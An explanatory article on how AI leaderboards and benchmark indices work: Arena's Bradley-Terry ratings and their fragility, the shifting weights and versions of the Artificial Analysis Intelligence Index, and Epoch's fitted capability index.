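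Giving each model a single strength score assumes that the model does not change over time, that its strength is the same for every prompt and voter, and that the odds in any battle depend only on the difference between the two models' strengths.

The first assumption sometimes fails because companies can update a model without announcing it or changing its name. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version had 1,201 points and the June version had 1,152. The team could not tell whether users preferred the older version, because that version was no longer on the site when some newer models arrived, and the voters or their prompts might have changed in the meantime. Arena now lists dated versions separately where it can.

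The second assumption hides disagreement among voters. Two models could have equal strengths because all voters find them equally good, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

The third assumption has the strongest mathematical consequences. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each has odds of 1.5 to one. The formula multiplies these odds and predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to one, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never met. The assumption lets Arena rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair, but it also rules out cycles.

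Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and that each pair meets in 100 battles. Each model then wins 60 battles against one opponent and 40 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. The fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although none of the pairings is even. More votes would shrink the margins of error but leave the scores equal. A buyer choosing only between A and B would do better to ignore the scores and look at the direct results.

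Uneven sampling can produce a false ranking from the same cycle. If A and B meet in 1,000 battles and the other two pairs in 100 each, an unweighted fit puts A 30 points above C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. A leads because it met B, the model it usually beats, so often. Arena's weights would restore the tie. They are useful because a single strength per model only approximates the votes. If it described them exactly, a large enough sample would give the same scores whichever pairs met most often.

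Cycles seem to matter little on Arena. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tried formulas that allow cycles, which predicted new votes hardly any better than plain Bradley-Terry. A cycle may appear among voters with a particular taste or on a particular kind of prompt, but across all votes the strongest models mostly beat the weaker ones.

### Votes between relatives

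Bakshi and colleagues found a different failure, which economists had predicted decades earlier. In a 1960 example from Gérard Debreu, a listener chooses between two recordings of the same piece. The recordings are nearly identical, so the choice depends on the few details that differ, and the slightly better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. When either recording is compared with a different kind of music, the result depends on the listener's taste. AI models also come in families of near-copies, so votes between models in the same family should be more lopsided than their scores imply.

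The researchers tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes, which covered 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

For unrelated pairs, k is 1, and a larger k means the votes are more lopsided than the gap in scores predicts. Excluding ties, k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one model, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

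Meta's Llama 3 comes in a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. Based on their results against shared opponents, the large version should have won 60.3% of their direct battles. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct battles in which voters picked a winner. These win rates correspond to score gaps of about 73 and 105 points.

The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. The multipliers stayed above 1 when the researchers restricted the data to English, to programming prompts or to other prompts, and when they adjusted for when models joined the site. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. The multiplier for versions is based on 17 pairs, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.76. The multipliers also depend on how ties are counted, because ties are more common between related models. When the researchers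 counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

Correcting for family relationships between models hardly changed the leaderboard's order. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by no more than eight, and no two models from the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so errors within families had little influence on the scores.

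The finding therefore has little effect on the ranking, but it weakens the claim that the gap in points between any two models gives their win rate. The gaps are least reliable for one of the comparisons developers care about most, a new version against the old one. A developer can avoid the problem by collecting votes that compare the two versions directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to measure the win rate between two related models to within three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many were collected.

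It is less clear why related models produce lopsided votes. The effect was associated with similar wording and formatting, which fits Debreu's explanation. But related models also tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, and Arena's data can't fully separate the two causes.

### How few votes decide first place

A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even when the ranking is computed from tens of thousands. Huang and colleagues examined a public set of 57,477 Arena votes in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and found that removing two votes was enough to swap them.

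The researchers estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, which avoided testing every possible pair of votes. They then removed the most influential votes and reran the full fit to check the result. In the two votes they found, the second-placed model had lost once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. Less probable results have more influence in a Bradley-Terry fit. When a strong model beats a weak one, its score barely moves because the fit already predicted the win, but a loss to the weak model lowers its score much more, even if the voter was careless or had unusual taste.

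Changing the top model on other leaderboards took more removals, but usually not many. On a web development leaderboard, it took 18 of 10,501 votes. Sports rankings have the same weakness, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. The most robust ranking was MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think that the experts and the questions probably explain this. It may also have helped that MT-bench compared only six models, because they found that wider gaps between models are harder to reverse.

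In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the analysis to votes that someone adds or reverses. Reversing three of the same 57,477 votes changed the leader. Their method needed five removals to do so, where Huang and colleagues had needed two, which shows that both methods are approximations that can miss the smallest set. They also found that removing one influential model from the data could reorder many of the others. Arena regularly retires models but still uses their old battles to compute the scores.

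These results describe the worst case, which is unlikely to happen by accident. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. The swaps at the top also happened between models with nearly equal scores. Making the lower model overtake the higher one so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took 13 times as many changes on average. Much of the fragility therefore comes from the rank column, which shows a single leader even when the scores are almost equal. Rank spreads help, but not completely. Huang and colleagues found boards where the intervals indicated one clear leader, yet removing a few votes meant it no longer led alone.

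Deliberate manipulation is more worrying because manipulators do not vote at random. Model names are hidden during a battle, but people can sometimes recognise a model from its answers and vote for their favourite. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. Sites can make this harder by requiring accounts, limiting how often people vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Arena has tested for abnormal voters since its early days, and in September 2025 it began to remove votes from people whose choices looked arbitrary. Such filters probably catch careless voters more reliably than careful manipulators, who would try to look like ordinary voters.

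### Whether the unit stays the same over time

An Arena point may not have meant the same thing in 2026 as in 2023, because the voters may have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between models that had stayed the same, such as dated versions, so any change in the verdicts on the same two models had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

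Arena's voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of unchanged models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The prompts do not seem to explain this rise, which persisted when the researchers allowed for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and when they looked only at easy questions in English. The arrival of fussier voters does not explain it alone either, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. People had apparently become used to better AI and begun to expect more from all of it.

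Their preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. It had fallen during 2023, but those months had few votes and few models. If Arena had asked people to score answers out of ten instead of choosing the better one, unchanged models would probably have appeared to get worse.

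The additional "both are bad" votes can still affect the scores, however, because they replaced votes for a winner. If a fit treats them as ties, they pull the two models' scores together. Suppose the stronger model in a pair wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, the average for 2024. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop that Chen and colleagues measured between January and August of that year, the gap between the models shrinks from about 82 points to about 65. This happens even though the stronger model still wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner. Leaving out ties would avoid the problem, but it would also ignore people who really couldn't choose.

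Comparisons over several years have more serious problems. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo led LMSYS's table with 1,217 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,527 points in November 2026 are 310 higher, which implies that it would beat GPT-4 Turbo 86% of the time. Few voters, if any, have seen those two models side by side. The 86% is inferred through a long chain of intermediate models, assuming at each link that odds multiply. Arena has also changed its weights, filters and mix of prompts since 2023. Gemini is surely much better, but the 86% is a guess. Arena could test it by bringing back a few old models and letting people vote on them against the new ones. LMSYS did this in 2023 with the March version of GPT-4, and after 1,000 new votes the old model was still doing well.

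## Weights in composite benchmark indices

The designer of a composite index has to write down the trade-offs that Arena's voters make privately, usually as weights in an average. If a model scores x₁, x₂, …, xₖ on k tests, and the weights w₁, w₂, …, wₖ add up to 1, its index score is

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The weights in a composite index determine how many points on one test offset a point lost on another, although people tend to read them as statements of how important each test is. A model that loses one point on test i keeps the same index score if it gains wᵢ/wⱼ points on test j. If test i has a weight of 15% and test j has a weight of 10%, a gain of 1.5 points on test j offsets a one-point loss on test i.

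Some of these rates look odd. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes two results from a test of factual knowledge. One is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The other is based on its hallucination rate, which rises when the model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Accuracy has twice the weight, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate.

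Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Under the weights used at the time, the increase lowered its index score by 0.56 points, which a seven-point gain in accuracy would have offset. That hallucination rate would be acceptable for trivia questions but probably not in a hospital pharmacy.

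### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, combines nine tests in four categories, each with 25% of the weight. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of every test:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
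| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Makes changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions | 10% accuracy, 5% avoiding hallucination |
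| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating. AI judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. They also check each submission against a list of requirements, and the firm turns those results into simulated matches. It then combines everything into one rating, R, and converts it to a fraction:

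(R − 500) / 2000

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its medium setting, anchors the rating scale at 1,000 and so scores 0.25, or 25 points out of 100. Every 20 rating points add one point to the test score, or 0.15 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index so that adding new models doesn't change the totals of older ones.

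Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, has worked out category scores for some of the models in it. In early November, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, had 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Its average is

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

and its official total was 26.0. Raschka warns that the two figures can differ, partly because of rounding and partly because the published AA-Briefcase rating may change after the firm has frozen the one in the total. The total of 26 gives no hint that the model scored three times as high on knowledge work as on science.

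### How weights can reverse an order

Two invented models illustrate how much the weights can affect index scores. The last two columns give their scores, first with equal weights and then with 40% for science and 20% for each other category.

| Model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Science at 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
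| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 42.5 | 44 |

A leads by 2.5 points under equal weights and trails by two when science counts double. If the other three categories keep equal shares, the models tie when science has exactly a third of the weight. With the categories in the order of the table, A's lead under any weights is

20w₁ − 20w₂ − 20w₃ + 30w₄

The order can change because some terms are positive and others negative. If A were at least as good as B in every category, which is called Pareto dominance, no term would be negative and no choice of weights could put B ahead. But if B leads in even one category, someone can put B first by giving that category nearly all the weight, though they might struggle to defend the choice.

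Weighted averages also disadvantage all-rounders. Suppose one model scores 100 on coding and 0 on teaching, a second scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. Neither specialist beats the third model on both tasks, and a school that needed tolerable coding and teaching would choose the third model. But whatever the weights, one of the specialists averages at least 50, so the all-rounder never comes first.

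Artificial Analysis limits such trade-offs inside some of its tests. On AutomationBench-AA, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, however much of the work it finished. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check. These rules are a form of trumping, but no such rule applies between tests, so a model can make up for careless work in business software by knowing more obscure facts.

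### Hidden weights

A test's stated weight determines how far the index moves when a model gains one point on that test. How much the test affects the ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If every model scores 95, the test has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra led by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10%. That test accounted for 1.9 points of the six-point gap, almost a third. AA-Briefcase had a larger weight, 15%, but Astra led by only about 85 rating points when Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test to the index that month. At the current conversion rate, that lead adds about 0.6 points to the gap.

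Statisticians can measure a test's real influence over a whole table of models. The share of the spread in index scores that comes from test j is

wⱼ × cov(xⱼ, I) / var(I)

where var(I) is the variance of the index scores, a measure of how spread out they are, and cov(xⱼ, I) is the covariance, which measures how far scores on the test rise and fall with the index. The shares add up to 1. Take two unrelated tests with equal weights, one with a standard deviation of 15 points between models and the other with a standard deviation of three. The first accounts for 96% of the spread and the second for 4%, although the designer gave each of them half the weight.

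The choice of scale therefore works like a weight. If Artificial Analysis divided AA-Briefcase ratings by 1,000 instead of 2,000, every gap within the range would count double. In version 4.3.2, the firm changed how it fitted the ratings and reported that the order of the models stayed largely the same. But because the index adds up ratings rather than ranks, changes in the gaps between models can change the totals even if the order stays the same.

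Removing easy questions has a similar effect. The index uses only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, because seven leading models solved the other 30 on all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one also solves 10 of the hard problems while the other solves 20. They score 57% and 71% on the full test, a gap of 14 points, but 25% and 50% on the hard problems alone, a gap of 25 points. The benchmark's stated weight is 10% either way, but dropping the easy problems makes the gap between these models count 1.75 times as much.

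The weight of a single question also depends on how many questions its benchmark has. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. Reliably passing one more science task adds 0.21 points to the index, as much as about 64 more correct answers on AA-Omniscience add through accuracy. Within Terminal-Bench-Science, the life sciences have 19 tasks and the earth sciences have eight, so the life sciences count more than twice as much. This may be only because the designers found more good biology tasks.

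Categories can also overlap. Coding officially has 25% of the weight, but models also run code or type commands in AA-Briefcase, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which together have another 40%. A model that uses the command line poorly can therefore lose points in three of the four categories. Vision also affects the index, even though Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning separately, because 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. A model that can't process images gets only the text of those questions but is still scored on all 1,000, so it can lose up to 2.7 index points.

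Grouping the same tests into different categories can change the result. Suppose the designer merges coding and science into "technical work" and gives each of the three resulting categories a third of the weight. Model A then averages 48.3 and model B 38.3, so A's lead grows from 2.5 points to 10. Both groupings weight their categories equally, and it is hard to say which is more neutral.

The largest hidden choice in weighting an index is which tests to leave out, since each of those gets a weight of zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, a test of practical tasks from 44 occupations, from its index, where it had carried 20% of the weight in June. The firm still runs the test. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, third with 1,856 points, within the margins of error of the leader's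 1,866. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 14th, counting different settings of one model separately. Yet according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had ranked first on the new version of the index the day after its launch, while Kimi was well behind the leaders. If the index had kept GDPval-AA, the two models' totals would have been closer.

### Ten versions in a year

Artificial Analysis used ten versions of the index in 2026, which makes it possible to see how the same models fare under different rules.

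Version 4.0 appeared in January. The firm removed three tests that the best models had nearly mastered, covering school-competition mathematics, programming puzzles and multiple-choice knowledge questions. It replaced them with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. According to VentureBeat, the aim was to measure whether AI can do the kind of work that people are paid for. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. This drop of almost a third resulted from the change in tests, so the December and January scores are not directly comparable.

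In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its index as a shift towards agents. The new version raised the weight of the agent category from 25% to 34%, cut general ability from 25% to 18%, and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions exactly, because leading models scored about the same on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* had reported a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5 a few days earlier, and under version 4.1 the model scored 60. GPT-5.5 fell by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about five points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell further, from 57 in the spring to 46. These unequal falls show that the new tests and weights suited some models much better than others.

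In August, version 4.1.1 mainly changed the AI models that decide whether answers are correct in three of the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the old graders with a newer one that agreed well with human judgment, and also updated a test of customer service in banking. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 in July to 63. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the two points that had separated the first model from the third in July.

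The sharpest changes came in September, over about a week, just after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that the firm considered saturated, meaning that top models scored too high for it to tell them apart. It also doubled the weight of tests with secret questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to prepare for them. Version 4.3 brought in a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster, followed the top two models through the changes:

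| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

A five-point lead shrank to two points and then disappeared, although neither model had changed. Fable was still better at AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, and Astra was better at Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63, but Artificial Analysis reports cost separately from the index, so it has no weight in the score.

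Artificial Analysis said it had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but had then decided it could wait no longer. There is no sign that it meant to help either company. Still, choosing when to revise an index gives its publisher some influence over the headlines a new model gets.

Version 5.0 followed on 27 October. The firm removed four tests, including GDPval-AA, and added FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection from one of the removed tests. It returned to four equal categories, moved GDP.pdf from general ability to knowledge work and halved its weight. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), private questions or answers now accounted for 60% of the weight. No model led on every test. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 was first overall with 58 points, 12 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi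 K3.1 Pro was counted as the best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, although its developer had promised to release the weights and had not yet done so. Under version 4.3, the gap between the top model and the best open model had been three points.

IT之家 attributes the wider gap to private tests, which it says removed points that open models owed to familiar public questions. That is plausible but probably only part of the explanation, because the gap between the lowest and highest reasoning settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 also grew, from 20 points to 29. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of that growth, since both settings use the same model with the same training. The new tests seem to spread all scores further apart. HLE-Diamond has a tenth of the weight, but it supplied about a quarter of the gap between Opus 5.5, which scored 68% on it, and Kimi, which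 scored 37%.

In November, version 5.0.1 corrected the grading of the physics problems, and by the end of the month Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.2. Scores from different versions don't belong on one chart. The firm now has a separate, statistically fitted Progress Index for comparisons over several years.

### New definitions at Arena

Arena's leaderboard for agents shows that redefining a component can matter as much as reweighting it. Arena revised two of its signals, Steerability and Bash Recovery, to give credit for avoiding mistakes as well as fixing them. Steerability covers users' corrections, and Bash Recovery measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command in Bash, a program for giving a computer typed commands.

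Since 30 September 2026, Arena has calculated Steerability from every turn it can judge in a conversation, and repeated corrections count more heavily than a single mistake that the agent fixes at once. On 12 October it renamed the other signal Bash Reliability and began to measure failures per command. It also began using an AI judge to detect failures by looking at what each command was for and what happened. The old rules had sometimes treated an empty search result as an error and missed real errors inside a chain of commands.

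Suppose one agent fails on two commands out of 100 and takes three turns to recover each time, while another fails on 20 but recovers in one turn each time. The second agent scores better under the old definition, but the first scores much better under the new one. Arena announced no change to the signals' weights, so someone who looked only at the weights would have missed the revision.

Recovery still matters to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, though, and Bash Reliability no longer measures it separately.

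### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The weights are arbitrary in the sense that Artificial Analysis doesn't derive them from anything. Every weight in version 5.0.1 is a multiple of five, and the four categories are equal, which looks more like a sensible default than a finding about the relative value of science and coding. The agent category had 25% of the weight in January, 34% in June and 30% in September, and its successor, knowledge work, had 25% in October. The usefulness of agents to buyers is very unlikely to have risen and fallen in the same way.

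But "arbitrary" can also mean chosen without reasons, and in that sense the charge is unfair. Artificial Analysis gave reasons for its main changes, and some are strong. Dropping a saturated test does little harm, because the leading models all do equally well on it and it no longer affects their order. It does remove information about weaker models, which may still differ on it. These reasons rule out many possible indices but leave more than one to choose from.

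The argument for giving private tests more weight is harder to assess. A high score is better evidence of skill when developers can't see the questions, but that doesn't show that the skill matters. Since each test has only one weight, that weight has to reflect both the importance of the skill and the reliability of the test. A skill that only a public test measures may therefore count for less than it should to a buyer who cares about it.

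Artificial Analysis defends the index as a synthesis. It concedes that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric is more useful for comparing language models. That is a strong claim for a formula the firm has revised so often. A better defence is that the firm publishes the weights, the results on each test and a history of every version. A reader who dislikes the formula can therefore recalculate the index with different weights, which nobody can do with the preferences of Arena's voters.

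Other publishers take their weights from outside data. The Vals AI Index covers several industries and weights each by its contribution to the US economy, according to Vyas, who keeps a personal ranking of models. Finance contributes about $2 trillion and law about $360 billion, so finance counts more than five times as much. For its set of six industry indices, Artificial Analysis starts from the tasks listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and weights each skill by how often it comes up in the industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

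Weights based on data such as economic output or task frequency are easier to defend than round numbers because other people can check them. Choosing the data is still a value judgement. Weights based on economic output may not suit a law firm, and the frequency of a task is a poor guide to its importance. A doctor writes notes every day and rarely sees a dangerous drug reaction, but a mistake about the reaction is much worse than a mistake in the notes. A statistical model can instead fit the weights to the test results, but this raises different problems.

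### User-set weights and sensitivity ranges

The simplest remedy is to let buyers choose their own weights, as Vyas does by hand in a personal ranking. For models without a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the ranking gives 40% to the Artificial Analysis index, 40% to an index from Vals AI and 20% to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. When a model has an Epoch score, Vyas first rescales it to the same average and spread as the other three components combined, so that it doesn't gain influence just because its numbers are further apart. However, rescaling also makes the result depend on which models are in the table.

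Weights are hard to choose well because a weight's effect depends on how much the models' scores vary. Most people would say honesty is very important, but if the models they are considering differ by only three points on a test of honesty, even a weight of 50% adds at most 1.5 points to the difference between two models on the index. It is more useful to ask how much it would matter to go from the worst available score on a test to the best. The answer depends on the spread of scores, so it may be quite different for a buyer choosing among three models than for one choosing among thirty.

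Users who set their own weights still can't give weight to a quality that nobody has measured. The school choosing between a careful coder and a good teacher could raise the weight of coding in the Intelligence Index, but not of teaching, because none of the nine tests measures it. To compare the models on teaching, the school would have to run its own test.

A second remedy is to publish the range of results that different reasonable weights produce. If each category may have between 20% and 30% of the weight, model A scores anywhere from 7 points above model B to 2 points below it. A publisher could print that range beside the equal-weight lead of 2.5 points to show that the order depends on the weights. Unlike Arena's confidence intervals, this range reflects disagreement about how much each category should count.

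The six industry indices offer a rough version of such a test. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these ranks for five leading models:

| Model | Finance | Strategy | Law | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
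| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Opus 5.5 came first on all six, so a buyer in any of these industries had some reason to trust its position without thinking hard about weights. Fable 5.1 was second for economics and seventh for healthcare, so no single rank would describe it well. Some of the differences in rank mean very little. On the strategy index, the models from second to seventh place all had 58 points after rounding, so GPT-6.1 Sol's seventh place was practically a tie for second. The firm also chooses different tests for each industry, so the table shows the combined effect of test selection and weighting.

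Under a sensitivity range, which applies John Broome's view of vague comparisons to weights, one model is definitely better than another only if it wins under every defensible set of weights. Someone still has to decide which weights are defensible. If each category may have any weight from 0% to 100%, a model is definitely better only if it Pareto-dominates the other. If the limits are 24% and 26%, model A beats model B every time, but the range hides the disagreement about weights that it was supposed to show.

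## General capability as a quantity fitted to benchmark scores

A publisher can estimate weights from the test results instead of choosing them by hand. Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each AI model has a latent capability, which cannot be observed directly but affects its score on every benchmark. A computer then searches for the capability values that best fit all the recorded scores.

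Fitting general capability to benchmark scores also works when some results are missing. A plain weighted average needs a score for every model on every test, but testers lose interest in a benchmark once the best models score close to 100%, so models released a few years apart may have no tests in common.

### Students who sat different exams

Schools had this problem long before AI developers did. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. Suppose Ana scored 73% on one maths paper and Ben scored 50% on another. Ana looks better, but Ben's paper may have been harder. A third student, Carla, sat both:

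| Student | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 73% | – |
| Ben | – | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 27% |

Carla's results suggest that the second paper was harder. Ana and Ben each beat her by 23 percentage points, but on different papers, and a point may be harder to earn on one than on the other. Comparing Ana with Ben requires a formula that relates a score to the student's ability and the paper's difficulty.

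### The equation

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for AI models. The expected score of model i on benchmark j is

1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)))

Cᵢ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, αⱼ, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that level. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

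If a model's capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 73% when the slope is 1 and 88% when the slope is 2. If its capability is one unit below, the predicted scores are 27% and 12%.

Suppose both maths papers have a slope of 1. Ana's 73% puts her one unit above the first paper's difficulty and Carla's 50% puts her level with it, so Ana is one unit ahead of Carla. On the second paper, Carla's 27% puts her one unit below the difficulty and Ben's 50% puts him level with it, so Ben is also one unit ahead of Carla. So Ana and Ben are equally able, although they sat different papers and scored 23 points apart.

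Overlapping tests link AI models in the same way, often through long chains. Because the slopes are also unknown, one shared model is not enough to connect two benchmarks. The computer has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the index, paid for the research, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

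In June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Some are old, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The old benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, but they connect early models to later ones.

### How the fit sets the weights

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

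A result on ARC-AGI is therefore better evidence than one on WeirdML when a model's capability is near 145. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, each one's influence on the estimate grows roughly with the square of its slope, so ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much. For a much stronger model, both expected scores are close to 100%, so neither result is very informative. Unlike a hand-chosen weight, which is the same for every model, a benchmark's weight here depends on the model being measured.

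People still choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. This is because they fitted the curve to whole benchmark scores, whereas item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, which many benchmark publishers don't release.

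According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate index for that field. The general index also leaves out speed and price.

### What the points mean

Like Arena's scale, this one has no natural zero. Its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

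Only differences between scores have meaning. The ratio of two scores depends on the scale, so GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude's on the ECI but was 46% higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used.

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the choice of curve. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curves to match and still predict the same scores. This would widen the gaps between the best models without changing the order of the models. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is or whether progress is speeding up.

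In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). How much difference five points make depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies halfway between the two models, Fable's expected score is 63% and Astra's is 37% if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope. With WeirdML's slope, the expected scores are 55% and 45%.

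Astra's score was 169 by then, up from 166 in September. Epoch fits all the models together, so new results for some models can change the scores of others.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch also changed its statistical method that autumn. The old version found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. The Bayesian version, described in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, starts with a wide range of possible values and calculates the probability of each combination, given the scores. Epoch publishes each model's average capability with a 90% credible interval. If the equation and its assumptions are right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that interval.

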